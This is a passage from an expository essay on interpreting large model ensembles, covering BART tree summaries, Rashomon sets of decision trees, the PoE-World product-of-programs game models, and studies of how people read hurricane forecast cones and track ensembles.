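Many different sets of trees add up to the same function. One tree that adds 0.02 for high-income districts has the same effect as two that add 0.01 each. The program can move an effect from one tree to another as it runs, so the seventeenth tree in one draw may have nothing in common with the seventeenth in the next. *Oblique Bayesian additive regression trees* (2024) notes that no single tree estimates the true function well, and that the questions in the trees are not optimal in any sense.

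One part-by-part summary is a count of how often each variable appears in a question. Chipman and colleagues found that this works less well with many trees, because the redundancy among them allows irrelevant variables to appear alongside the relevant ones. Using fewer trees makes the counts more informative, but too few trees make the predictions much worse.

One could also merge all the trees into a single tree that makes the same predictions. *Computing Affine Combinations, Distances, and Correlations for Recursive Partition Functions* (2015) gives an algorithm for this, but warns that the merged tree may be too large to comprehend. Suppose each of 200 trees splits once, with 20 different thresholds for each of ten variables. The thresholds divide each variable's range into 21 intervals, so the merged tree could need 21^10 leaves, or about 17 trillion.

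The same 200 trees would fit on ten graphs because each tree depends on only one variable. A person can add up the 20 trees for income and plot their combined effect as a single curve, then do the same for the other nine variables. Averaging over 1,000 draws still leaves ten curves, so a person could survey this mixture of 200,000 trees by looking at ten graphs and adding the values.

A function is additive if it is a sum of separate effects of each variable. BART trees often split on more than one variable, so their sum is not exactly additive. But the prior gives 88 per cent of its weight to trees with at most three leaves, which can involve at most two variables. *Generalized Bayesian Additive Regression Trees Models* (2022) cites heuristic arguments and proofs that BART favours approximately additive functions. This gives some reason to expect a simple model to come close to the average,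 but does not guarantee it.

### Finding the closest simple model

Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2020), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, propose keeping the large model for prediction and using a simpler one to explain what it does. The analyst chooses a class of readable functions, Γ, such as linear or additive functions, and a set of n inputs at which to compare them with the large model. The summary is the function γ in Γ that minimises

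(1/n) × Σ [f̂(x_i) − γ(x_i)]² + penalty(γ)

The optional penalty discourages complicated summaries. If Γ contains the linear functions and there is no penalty, this is ordinary linear regression fitted to the large model's predictions instead of to the data.

The summary should reflect the large model's uncertainty, so Woody and colleagues repeat the fit for every draw from the posterior. A thousand draws give a thousand lines, and the spread of their slopes for income shows how uncertain the effect of income is. The analyst uses the data only once, to compute the original posterior, and can then try several summaries without refitting the data. Refitting for each summary would make the results look more certain than they are.

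The main measure of fit is the share of the variation in the large model's predictions that the summary reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ [f(x_i) − γ(x_i)]² / Σ [f(x_i) − f̄]²

Here f̄ is the model's average prediction over the chosen inputs. A second measure, φ, compares the summary with the actual outcomes y_i:

φ = √((1/n) × Σ [y_i − γ(x_i)]²) / σ − 1

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Roughly, φ is how much wider the prediction intervals would become if someone used the summary in place of the large model.

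How high R² needs to be depends on what the summary is for. Suppose the caretaker fits a linear summary to her mixture's verdicts, counting an alarm as 1 and no alarm as 0, with all eight kinds of night equally common. The best such summary multiplies the number of features that hold by 0.5 and subtracts 0.25. It is off by 0.25 every night, so its R² is only 75 per cent, but rounding its output to 0 or 1 gives the right verdict every time.

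### House prices in California

Woody and colleagues tried the method on house prices in Californian census tracts, which are small areas used for collecting statistics. The large model predicted the logarithm of the median house value from income, population, number of rooms, longitude and latitude, and accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the real values. It was a Gaussian process rather than BART, so it put a prior directly on smooth functions, but the method works the same way for any model that supplies posterior draws.

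| Summary | R² against the large model | Increase in interval width (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 66% | 57% |
| Additive | 76% | 40% |
| Additive, with a joint effect of longitude and latitude | 81% | 35% |

The linear summary fitted poorly, so the next summary allowed each variable's effect to be a curve. This fitted better, but because the summary was additive, moving north still had the same effect at every longitude. That is unrealistic in California, where Santa Barbara, on the coast, and Lake Tahoe, in the mountains, are at roughly the same longitude.

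To find out what the additive summary was missing, Woody and colleagues subtracted its predictions from the large model's and fitted a small regression tree to the differences. Longitude and latitude appeared near the top of the tree, which suggested that their effects depended on each other. They then tried adding a joint effect for each pair of variables among longitude, latitude, income and rooms. The pair of longitude and latitude improved the fit by far the most, and adding a second pair made little difference. A joint effect of longitude, latitude and income improved the fit noticeably, but they judged that it would make the summary too hard to interpret.

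Woody and colleagues also tested the search on simulated data in which they knew which two variables interacted. An additive summary had an R² of 61 per cent, which rose to about 96 per cent when they included the right pair. That pair gave the largest improvement in 98.9 per cent of 1,000 repetitions. This worked because the large model had learned the interaction. They warn that the search may break down with more than about 100 variables, because there are too many pairs to try.

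When no simple summary fits everywhere, an analyst can fit one to a smaller region. Linear summaries showed that income had less effect on predicted prices in the Bay Area than in Greater Los Angeles or Fresno. The summaries usually fit better in smaller regions, but the one for Los Angeles County fit worse than the one for Greater Los Angeles, which also includes Orange County.

### Summaries of distributions and groups

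Bolfarine, Lopes and Carvalho (2025), in *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models*, extend the method to models that estimate a whole distribution or sort data into groups. Flexible models of this kind often predict well but produce too many groups to interpret. Bolfarine and colleagues approximate the mixture prediction with a weighted sum of a few bell curves, starting with one and adding more. They choose the number of curves using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra code length from using the summary's probabilities in place of the mixture's.

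In one example, they fitted a flexible model to the velocities of 82 galaxies and summarised the result with three or four bell curves. As in the housing example, they carried the posterior through to the summary, which gave it 95 per cent bands and a measure of how uncertain each galaxy's group was. The number of curves reflects a trade-off between simplicity and fit, so a summary with three curves does not show that there are exactly three kinds of galaxy.

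### What a good fit can hide

A surrogate summary is faithful to the large model only over the inputs the analyst used to compare them. For the regional housing summaries, Woody and colleagues scattered 1,000 artificial census tracts evenly across each area and drew their incomes, populations and room counts from a bell-shaped distribution. A summary that fits these tracts may fit less well where most people live. If the large model is wrong, a summary that matches it perfectly will repeat its mistakes.

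A summary can have a high R² and still be far off in a few cases. Suppose a model's predicted house prices have a standard deviation of $200,000, and a summary matches them exactly in 999 of every 1,000 tracts but is $1 million off in the remaining one. The summary's R² is still 97.5 per cent. It would work well for someone who wants a general picture of the market, but not for a buyer in a tract where it is wrong.

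The uncertainty bands can also leave out the most important predictions. If 2 per cent of the posterior draws predict serious harm, as in the water company example, a 95 per cent interval that cuts off 2.5 per cent at each end will omit all of them.

Even a perfect fit does not show why the mixture gives its answers. The formula 0.40A + 0.35B + 0.25C reproduces the caretaker's probabilities exactly, but the mixture consists of three rival theories, in each of which only one feature matters. Someone who saw only the formula could reasonably conclude that the door, the lights and the lift each add to the chance of an alarm. If the alarm sounds on a night when only the door is open, two of the theories are refuted and the formula becomes A, whereas it would stay the same if the features really did add up.

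Summaries with fewer variables can mislead in a similar way. Using US crime data, Woody and colleagues found that six of 15 variables were enough to reproduce about 95 per cent of the variation in a larger model's predictions. Two of the variables were closely correlated, and when the summary dropped one, the other took over its predictive power. A reader of the summary might conclude that the missing variable was irrelevant, when it was almost interchangeable with one that remained.

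Woody and colleagues answer worries about fit by noting that their method measures and reports how much the summary leaves out. If the fit is poor, the analyst can look for a pattern in the errors, choose a richer summary or narrow the region, and the user decides when the summary is good enough. This is an advantage over a diagram of probable arrows, which usually comes without any measure of how well it predicts. The large model also remains available, so an analyst worried about rare errors can search for the inputs where the summary does worst. Better measurement would not solve the problem of reasons, however, because the caretaker's formula has no error to measure.

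### Listing every good tree

One way to keep the reasons is to list the theories themselves. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, do this for small decision trees that each make a complete yes-or-no prediction without the help of any others. Their program, TreeFARMS, scores each tree by

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

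If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce the error rate by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. The program returns every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best score. These trees form the Rashomon set for that threshold.

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) notes that there are about 8.4 × 10^18 possible trees with up to four splits in a row on 20 yes-or-no features. TreeFARMS cannot score that many, so it builds trees piece by piece and works out the best score each unfinished tree could achieve if its remaining branches made as few errors as the data allow. If even that score misses the threshold, the program discards every tree that could be grown from the unfinished one.

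The number of trees it finds depends heavily on the settings. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants that records whether they reoffended within two years, it found 1,365 trees with λ at 0.01 and a threshold of 5 per cent. Lowering λ to 0.005 and raising the threshold to 15 per cent increased the number to about 10^12, which would take over 30,000 years to read at one tree a second.

Xin and colleagues also compared TreeFARMS with sampling. On the Monk2 dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds, while BART with one tree per draw found only 488 distinct trees. This is partly because a posterior sampler is meant to visit trees in proportion to their weight rather than list them all. But Chipman and colleagues had reported that samplers for single trees tend to get stuck near one large tree, so the small sample may also have missed much of the posterior.

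### Browsing the list

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for exploring these sets. The tool arranges the trees in concentric rings according to their questions. The innermost ring shows the first question, and each section's size reflects how many trees it leads to. A user can click on a section to see only its trees, open several trees side by side, or filter them by accuracy, height and features.

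In one of their scenarios, a data scientist looks through the 1,365 COMPAS trees and sees that more than half begin with a question about prior crimes. She searches and finds that every tree uses them somewhere. She then excludes trees that use age or sex, which leaves 33, and picks one that is accurate and short enough to memorise. In another scenario, a developer finds that all 911 trees for evaluating cars begin with either passenger capacity or safety, and chooses two that use only those features.

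These patterns would be hard to find by reading the trees one at a time. But both users are hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues leave the study of how people choose among equally accurate models to future research. They also say that their prototype does not scale to trees with many features or levels. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) claims that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if someone organises them effectively, but the display it shows as an example has only 1,365 models.

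The tool is also designed to help people choose a tree, which is different from understanding an average. The predictions of the data scientist's favourite tree are easy to explain, but its prediction for a particular defendant could differ from those of most of the other 1,364 trees. If a court used the average of all the trees, she would still need something like a surrogate summary to anticipate the results. A Rashomon set also does not define how to take that average, because it has a cut-off instead of weights.

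### Fewer trees to read

Like the fitted equations, many trees on such a list are written differently but make the same predictions. A tree that predicts "yes" only when two features hold can test either one first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) converts each tree to a standard logical form and counts the distinct forms. It found a substantial number of trees with identical logic in the Rashomon sets for four datasets, including COMPAS. Keeping one tree for each logical form would shorten the list without losing any predictions.

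A user could shorten the list further by keeping one tree from each group of similar ones. Xin and colleagues keep the best tree for each set of features and map those trees by how different they are. This shows some of the variety in the set, but the omitted trees may disagree with their representatives on particular cases. Another approach, in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025), generates trees in order from the best score down, so the user can stop at any number. But the first hundred trees may be similar to one another, since the order depends only on their scores.

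Other researchers have tried to make the list faster to compute or more complete. Heile and colleagues use quick estimates of how good a branch could become, and report finding nearly all the trees on the list in far less time and memory than earlier programs. *ArborEnum* (2026) addresses a limitation of methods that require yes-or-no features, which must first turn a variable such as age into a few questions, like "over 25?". A coarse choice of questions can miss good trees and important variables.

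Removing duplicates also matters for people who never read the individual trees. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) points out that redundant trees can distort estimates of uncertainty when the trees vote as a committee, because a rule gets one vote for each way it is written. Counts in a display like TimberTrek's have the same weakness. If more than half the trees start with prior crimes, this may be partly because rules that use prior crimes can be written as trees in more ways.

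## Products of small programs: parts that act together instead of competing

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns how video games work. A language model writes hundreds of short programs, each describing one regularity, such as what happens when the player touches a ladder. Like BART, the system combines many pieces into one theory, but it multiplies their predictions instead of adding them. "PoE" stands for "product of experts", and the experts are the programs.

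The phrase "many small hypotheses" could describe either a mixture or a product. In a mixture, each hypothesis is a complete account of the data, and at most one is true. The pieces of a product each cover part of the world, and they can all be true at once. The Scientist AI proposal involves both, since it calls for averaging over theories that would ideally each consist of many small mechanisms.

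### How PoE-World learns a game

PoE-World gets its input from a separate program called OCAtari, not from the screen. OCAtari reads the memory of an Atari game and lists the objects in play, with their types, positions and speeds. PoE-World starts from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, or under a minute of play. The demonstration shows the basic mechanics but is not a successful game.

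Ten modules then send short stretches of the demonstration to the language model GPT-4o. One module describes a single step of the game in words and prompts GPT-4o for possible reasons for each change. In the prompt's example, a player touching both a ladder and an unidentified object starts to climb. One suggested reason is that touching a ladder sets the player's vertical speed to −4, and another is that touching the unidentified object does so. In response to a second request, GPT-4o turns each reason into a short Python program.

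Each program usually sets one property of one type of object. PoE-World turns the program into a probability distribution by giving most of the probability to the value the program sets and a little to every other value. It treats all values as equally likely for any property the program leaves alone. For each property of each object, it then combines the programs' distributions:

p(y) = (1/Z) × Π p_i(y)^θ_i

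Here p_i(y) is the probability that program i gives to the value y, θ_i is the program's weight, and Z rescales the results so they add up to one. A program with weight 0 has no effect, and one with weight 2 counts as two copies. The weights do not have to add up to one, and a weight is not the probability that its program is correct.

An optimiser chooses the weights that make the observed play as probable as possible, with a penalty for large weights. PoE-World drops any program whose weight is below 0.01 and repeats the whole process when it has new observations. This produces one set of programs with one set of weights, so PoE-World has a single theory rather than a posterior over theories.

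A program can affect only the situations it is about if it makes a uniform prediction everywhere else. A uniform prediction multiplies every value's probability by the same number, and dividing by Z cancels that number. A program about ladders therefore has no effect on a player who is nowhere near one.

### Combining the same two predictions both ways

Suppose the player presses the left button while the character is standing on a belt that carries things to the right. One program describes the effect of the button and another describes that of the belt.

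| | Moves left | Stays still | Moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button program | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Belt program | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Mixture with equal weights | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Product with both weights at 1 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

The mixture treats the programs as alternatives, in which either the button or the belt controls the character. Each program makes movement likely, so the mixture does too. The product applies both programs at once by multiplying their probabilities. Before rescaling, staying still gets 0.19 × 0.19 = 0.0361, while moving left and moving right each get 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. Staying still is the most likely outcome because each direction has a probability of only 0.01 under one of the programs.

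A mixture's probability for an outcome always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that its theories give. A product's probability can fall outside this range, and here the product gives 0.69 to an outcome that each program alone makes rather unlikely. The product's answer is the sensible one in this case, because a push to the left and a push to the right should roughly cancel.

But the 0.19 does not appear in either program. The button program would only set the speed to −1, and the belt program would only set it to +1. PoE-World adds the smaller probabilities when it converts the programs into distributions. If it had split the remaining 0.20 evenly, giving 0.10 to each of a program's two less likely outcomes, the product would give staying still a probability of only 0.06. Someone who had read both programs and knew their weights could not tell how likely staying still was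 without knowing how the conversion works.

### Scores in Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong, an electronic table tennis game, and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to cross a room full of hazards to collect a key. They also made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout and more enemies. They gave PoE-World no demonstrations of the altered versions.

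PoE-World only predicts what will happen, so a separate planner searches for actions with good predicted results. The experiments compared this combination with three other methods. PPO is a standard method that learns by trial and error, ReAct uses a language model to choose each action, and WorldCoder uses one to write the whole game as a single program. WorldCoder had the same planner as PoE-World. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21, and a positive score in Montezuma's Revenge means the player got the key.

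| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost badly at Pong, but it was the only method that got the key. Its score of 100 overstates its reliability, because the planner could try several times with the same world model. The planner succeeded in five of nine attempts at the original game and four of nine at the altered one. The success rate also depended on a second kind of program, which rules out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the platform. Without those programs, the planner succeeded in two of nine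 attempts at each version.

The comparison with WorldCoder matters most for readability, since both systems produce code that a person could read. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines, while PoE-World's had more than 4,000. The shorter program wrongly allowed the player to fly around the map, and WorldCoder's programs sometimes included bullets that do not exist in the game. PoE-World's longer program captured how platforms and ladders limit movement, and it predicted the complete next state in 31 per cent of test frames, compared with 10 per cent for WorldCoder.

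For Pong, a much shorter program may be enough. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that chooses the actions directly. It scored +18, while PoE-World scored −17 when they ran it. The shorter program's central rule is to move the paddle to where the ball will be five time steps later. A person who knows this rule can anticipate most of what the paddle will do, whereas anticipating PoE-World's moves requires knowing both what its programs predict and what its planner will find. But the rule is useful only for playing Pong, and can't be used to predict what would happen with a second ball.

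### Reading the programs and removing them

A single prediction is easier to trace in a product than in a mixture. A person needs to look only at the programs that set the predicted property and whose conditions hold at that moment, rather than at every theory with appreciable weight.

The programs are also short. One example from Piriyakulkij and colleagues sets the player's horizontal speed to −1 if no button is pressed and the player is touching a conveyor belt. A programmer could read it in a minute, although she would need to find out that "touch_side=3" refers to the player's feet. If she knew the rule was false, she could delete it without changing the others. WorldCoder's single program has no weights to lower, so correcting it means rewriting part of the code.

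Deleting a program can have a large effect, however. In the belt example, deleting the belt program raises the probability of moving left from 0.15 to 0.80. PoE-World's pruning is safer, because a program with weight 0.01 has little influence. Even if the program gives an outcome one chance in a million, it only multiplies that outcome's score by about 0.87. But a hundred programs with weight 0.01 that make the same prediction have as much combined influence as one program with weight 1, so deleting them all would remove an important rule.

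The weights can also be arbitrary. Suppose that in the demonstration the player always touches the ladder and the unidentified object together. The ladder program and the object program then make the same predictions, so the fit depends only on the sum of their weights. A weight of 1 for the ladder program and 0 for the object program fits as well as the reverse, or as 0.5 for each, and the penalty for large weights is the same in all three cases. But in a new room with a ladder and no unidentified object, putting all the weight on the ladder program predicts climbing with full confidence, while putting it all on the object program does not predict climbing. The two programs are rival explanations even though they are multiplied together, so the pieces of a product do not always all hold at once.

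Interactions also build up over time. The program that sets the player's speed affects where the player lands, which determines which programs apply at the next step. Ahmed and colleagues warn that small mistakes in such world models are hard to debug and easily compound over a long simulation. A person who has checked every program separately may still be surprised by where the player is fifty steps later.

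### Keeping the rules out of each other's way

Later systems deal with overlaps in different ways. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes OneLife, which also multiplies weighted predictions, but each of its laws has an explicit condition and predicts only the few properties it governs. When the condition is false, the law is left out of the calculation. This makes it easier for a reader to see where each law applies.

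Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on a survival game with randomly moving zombies, where it had to learn from a single life. They measured how often each model assigned the highest probability to the true next state when it was presented with several impossible ones. OneLife did this 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 8.5 per cent for random guessing. When they kept the same laws but fitted the weights with PoE-World's method, the figure was 10.8 per cent, which was lower than the 13.0 per cent they got without fitting the weights at all.

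They blame irrelevant programs, whose uniform predictions they say add noise. But an exactly uniform prediction cancels when the product is rescaled, so the problem must come from predictions that are not quite uniform or from the fitting itself. Even the best result is under one in five.

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids weights altogether. A language model writes one program with its rules in a fixed order of priority, so when two rules conflict, a reader can look up which one takes precedence. In the belt example, she would find whether the button overrides the belt or the reverse. The program could also contain a special rule for when both apply, but someone would have to write it, whereas a product can produce an answer for a combination nobody anticipated.

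Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches by checking whether each model predicted the player's exact position after several frames of the same action. On average across five language models used as planners, their program was right 91 per cent of the time in the game Assault and PoE-World 36 per cent, but in Skiing the figures were 27 and 24 per cent. PoE-World did better on frames from random play in a third game, Alien. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the priority order, because their program also received a file of background information about each game, including the maze layout in Montezuma's Revenge. They also replaced PoE-World's own planner, which took too long to run.

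Another way to keep a world model readable is to simplify it as it grows. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that maintains one program for each unfamiliar puzzle game, checks it against everything observed so far, and rewrites it in a simpler form. The agent solved 15 of 25 public games completely. PoE-World removes programs with low weights but never replaces fifty special cases with one general rule, which might be the simplification a reader needs most.

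### A posterior over assemblies of programs

A Bayesian version of PoE-World would give a posterior weight to each possible assembly, meaning a set of programs together with their θ weights. Three hundred programs can form 2^300 sets, even without counting different θ weights. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, take a step in this direction with a prior on the θ weights that favours programs that predict no change. But they keep only the most probable setting of the weights, which is again the top theory. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) aims for a posterior over competing programs and their parameters, but each candidate is a complete simulator.

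To understand a posterior over assemblies, a reader would have to work out how the programs interact inside each assembly, and then how the average of the assemblies behaves. Suppose half of the posterior weight belongs to assemblies that explain climbing by the ladder, and half to assemblies that explain it by the unidentified object. A part-by-part summary would give each program a probability of 0.5. Keeping only the programs with a probability above one half would produce a model that is not in the posterior, in which the player cannot climb. Keeping both at full strength would also produce a model outside the posterior, which would count the same evidence twice and be overconfident wherever the two objects appear together.

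In a room with only a ladder, the average would give climbing a probability of about one half, which fairly reflects the demonstration. PoE-World has a single set of weights, so it cannot distinguish uncertainty left by the demonstration from randomness in the game.

### Would the programs be readable without their labels?

The objection that Bayesian networks are no more legible than neural networks comes from John Wentworth's 2022 post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. He takes a textbook causal graph in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and slippery. The graph's mathematics would be the same if random strings replaced the words that make it look easy to understand. The same graph could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

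Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means connecting its internal parts to things in the world. Researchers who study a neural network might look for a neuron that reliably responds to trees. If the labels were removed from a causal graph, they would have to look for the node that represents trees, which seems to him essentially the same problem. He thinks labels can even do harm, because a person who sees a node called "sprinkler" may assume without checking that it tracks sprinklers, a mistake nobody makes with an unlabelled neuron.

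PoE-World partly avoids the problem because people supplied its labels. "Player" and "ladder" come from OCAtari, whose developers worked out where each game stores the positions of its objects. But OCAtari missed some objects and misplaced the boundaries of others, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair it by hand for both games. Without the repairs, a program about touching a ladder would sometimes have applied when the player was not touching one, which is the kind of error Wentworth describes. The repairs also suggest that human-made labels have a practical advantage, because people know what each label should refer to and can check it against the screen.

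A later reviewer of the post agrees with its main point but calls the title too strong, because size matters as well as labels. A probabilistic model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but nobody can understand either if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion. The reviewer suggests the more defensible claim that systems built on logic and probability "can be giant inscrutable messes too". PoE-World's 4,000-line model of Montezuma's Revenge is small enough for one programmer to read, but it covers only part of one game from the 1980s.

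### Understanding shared among many people

Another commenter replied that a large symbolic system can be far more understandable than a neural network, even if no one person understands all of it. The commenter gave as examples the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software, and an epidemic simulator. Each models a complicated part of the world, and people designed, built and improved all three.

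Elsewhere in the discussion, Wentworth said he thinks large programs written by people have the same flaw as his causal graph. Their variables gradually stop meaning what their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs. He added that the problem is much worse in a machine-generated system of the same size.

The game engine suggests that a system need not be opaque just because no one person can survey it. An engineer who works on lighting can rely on the collision code without reading it, much as mathematicians rely on one another's proofs. She can do this because someone wrote the collision code for a known purpose, tested it, and limited how it affects the rest of the engine. PoE-World's programs also have clear boundaries, but no author can explain why a particular program is there, and the optimiser sets all the weights together.

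A team could still divide the work, preferably by assigning each person a property rather than a batch of programs, because only programs that set the same property are multiplied together. One person, for instance, would read every program that affects the player's vertical speed and look for duplicates and conflicts. The team would then need to run long simulations to catch errors that build up over many steps, which no single member could notice.

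The PoE-World experiments did not test whether this would work. They show that hundreds of short programs can predict a game well enough to plan in it, and that the modular version did better than a single short program. Piriyakulkij and colleagues describe differences between the programs of PoE-World and WorldCoder, but they report no test of whether people understand either. Dong and colleagues call their own world models interpretable, but they state that their work involved no human-subject data. In a direct test, people would be given the programs and a new room and asked to predict where the player will end up. They would then try to find a false rule planted among the others.

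## Hurricane tracks: what people learn from many forecasts and from one summary

Hurricane forecasting provides some evidence about how people read a large set of possibilities. Forecasters run a model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and can draw the resulting set of predicted tracks, called an ensemble, on one map. The US National Hurricane Center is better known for a single shape, the "cone of uncertainty", which starts at the storm and widens along the forecast path. *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* (Witt and Clegg, 2021) explains that the cone captures two thirds of the forecast errors from a five-year sample. The storm's centre therefore has about a one in three chance of leaving the cone.

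Before the cone appeared in 2002, the maps showed only a line for the official forecast. According to PreventionWeb, experts urged people not to "focus on the skinny line". That line was like the top theory in a mixture. An ensemble of tracks is more like a sample from the posterior, and the cone is more like a summary of the posterior.

### Mistaking the width of the cone for the size of the storm

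In 2016, Ian Ruginski and colleagues compared five displays: three versions of the cone, a single central track, and an ensemble of tracks. Participants predicted how much damage a hurricane would do at a given place. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) recount in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* that people who saw a cone expected more damage at the centre of the path later in the forecast than earlier, while people who saw the ensemble expected less damage later. Those who saw a cone were also more likely to say the display showed the storm growing. The cone widens because the storm's position gets harder to predict, and it contains no information about the storm's size.

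More damage could mean a larger storm or a stronger one, so Padilla and colleagues ran an experiment that separated the two. They analysed answers from 179 students at the University of Utah, each of whom judged 72 maps with either a cone or an ensemble. Every map marked an oil rig and gave the storm's current size or wind speed. The students had to assume the storm would hit the rig, then choose its size on arrival from nine circles or its wind speed from nine gauges. Neither display gave any reason to expect a change, so the correct answer was always the starting value.

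At the centre of the path, students who saw the cone raised their estimates of the hurricane's size by 0.69 of a step more than students who saw the tracks, and their estimates of wind speed by 0.85 of a step more. Afterwards, 70 per cent of the cone group and 39 per cent of the track group wrongly agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger (a difference of 0.66 standard deviations). The cone's width represents the forecasters' uncertainty about the path, but only 39 per cent of the cone group and 53 per cent of the track group agreed that the forecasters became less certain over time.

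The students who saw the tracks also mistakenly gave lower wind speeds for rigs farther from the centre, by about 0.4 of a step per 100 km, twice the decline among those who saw the cone. Padilla and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had understood the distribution, since outlying places are less likely to be hit. But the instructions told the students to assume a hit, so the spread of the tracks should not have affected their answers. They may have understood the chance of a hit but wrongly used it to estimate wind speed.

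### Inside and outside the line

The cone's outline also misleads people about risk. Danger declines gradually with distance from the forecast path, but people tend to treat places just outside the cone as much safer than places just inside. Witt, Labe and Clegg (2022) found that people's sense that they should evacuate or prepare fell steeply with distance when they saw the cone, and more gradually when they saw icons moving along many possible tracks. A threshold for including arrows in a causal graph likewise makes a gradual difference look like a sharp one.

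Witt and Clegg tested moving icons on non-experts in four experiments. In the first, 19 students in Colorado set the size of an evacuation zone, and they treated a larger area as at risk when shown the icons than when shown the cone. In another, static tracks produced evacuation rates similar to those for moving icons, which suggests that seeing many tracks matters more than seeing them move. Witt and Clegg regard the larger zones as a sign of better understanding, because people usually underestimate the risk outside the cone. That is plausible, but a larger zone is not always better, since evacuating people who are in little danger also has drawbacks.

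A summary can also hide that the possibilities fall into groups. When Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, a number of forecast tracks ran up either the east or the west coast. Witt and Clegg point out that the cone did not show that these paths were more likely than others. An ensemble can show both groups, and people seem to notice them. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023) found that non-experts' judgements of risk depended on how dense the icons were and whether they formed one cluster or two. This is encouraging for mixtures of theories, which can also divide into competing groups whose average resembles none of them.

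### When one track crosses the rig

People who see an ensemble can give too much weight to a single track. The tracks are a sample, and another set of runs would put them in slightly different places. A town's risk therefore depends on how dense the tracks are around it, not on whether one crosses it. To test whether people understand this, Padilla and colleagues marked two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the ensemble, but on half the maps a track crossed the farther rig and missed the nearer one.

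The 43 students in this experiment chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when a track crossed it, but in only 12 of 688 when a track crossed the nearer rig. Padilla and colleagues then repeated the test with 35 students who could also answer that the damage would be equal. When a track crossed the farther rig, these students chose that rig in 238 of 560 trials, "equal" in 140, and the nearer rig, which was the correct answer, in the remaining 182, or about a third. When a track crossed the nearer rig, they chose the farther one only once.

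Drawing more tracks weakens the effect but does not remove it. In *Visual-spatial biases in ensemble cognition*, Padilla (2018) showed 200 students maps with 9, 17, 33 or 65 tracks and one oil rig, and asked them to rate the expected damage from 1 to 7. The maps came in pairs that differed by a single track. On one map that track crossed the rig, and on the other it was in the mirror-image position on the opposite side of the ensemble. Both maps are equally good samples of the same forecast, so students should have rated them about the same.

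| Tracks on the map | Average rating with a track on the rig | Average rating with the track moved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.55 | 2.84 | 1.71 |
| 17 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 1.28 |
| 33 | 3.98 | 2.80 | 1.18 |
| 65 | 4.24 | 2.68 | 1.56 |

With nine tracks, moving one of them changed the average rating by more than a quarter of the scale's range. Some reaction is reasonable if a person has little other information, since one track in nine is 11 per cent of the sample. With 33 tracks, one track is only 3 per cent of the sample, but the change in the average rating was just 31 per cent smaller. If people had reacted in proportion to the track's share of the sample, the change would have been nearly three quarters smaller.

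Padilla had not expected the effect to grow again with 65 tracks. One explanation is that people thought the crowded map was complete, which would give them a reason to regard any place between the tracks as safe. Of the students who saw 65 tracks, 58 per cent believed that the map showed every path the hurricane could take, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw nine. In the 65-track group, students who believed this raised their ratings by 1.68 points when a track crossed the rig, and the others raised theirs by 1.38.

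A long list of theories could create the same false impression. In the water company example, an engineer who mistook twenty sampled theories for the full list could wrongly conclude that lead was not a concern.

The design may have exaggerated the effect. Padilla left a gap around the rig so that only one track could touch it, and she notes that this may have drawn attention to the track. *Visualizing Uncertain Tropical Cyclone Predictions using Representative Samples from Ensembles* (Liu, Padilla and colleagues, 2019) proposes drawing a representative sample of tracks. This could prevent misleading clumps and gaps, but any set of lines will still cross some towns and miss others.

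### Explaining the display

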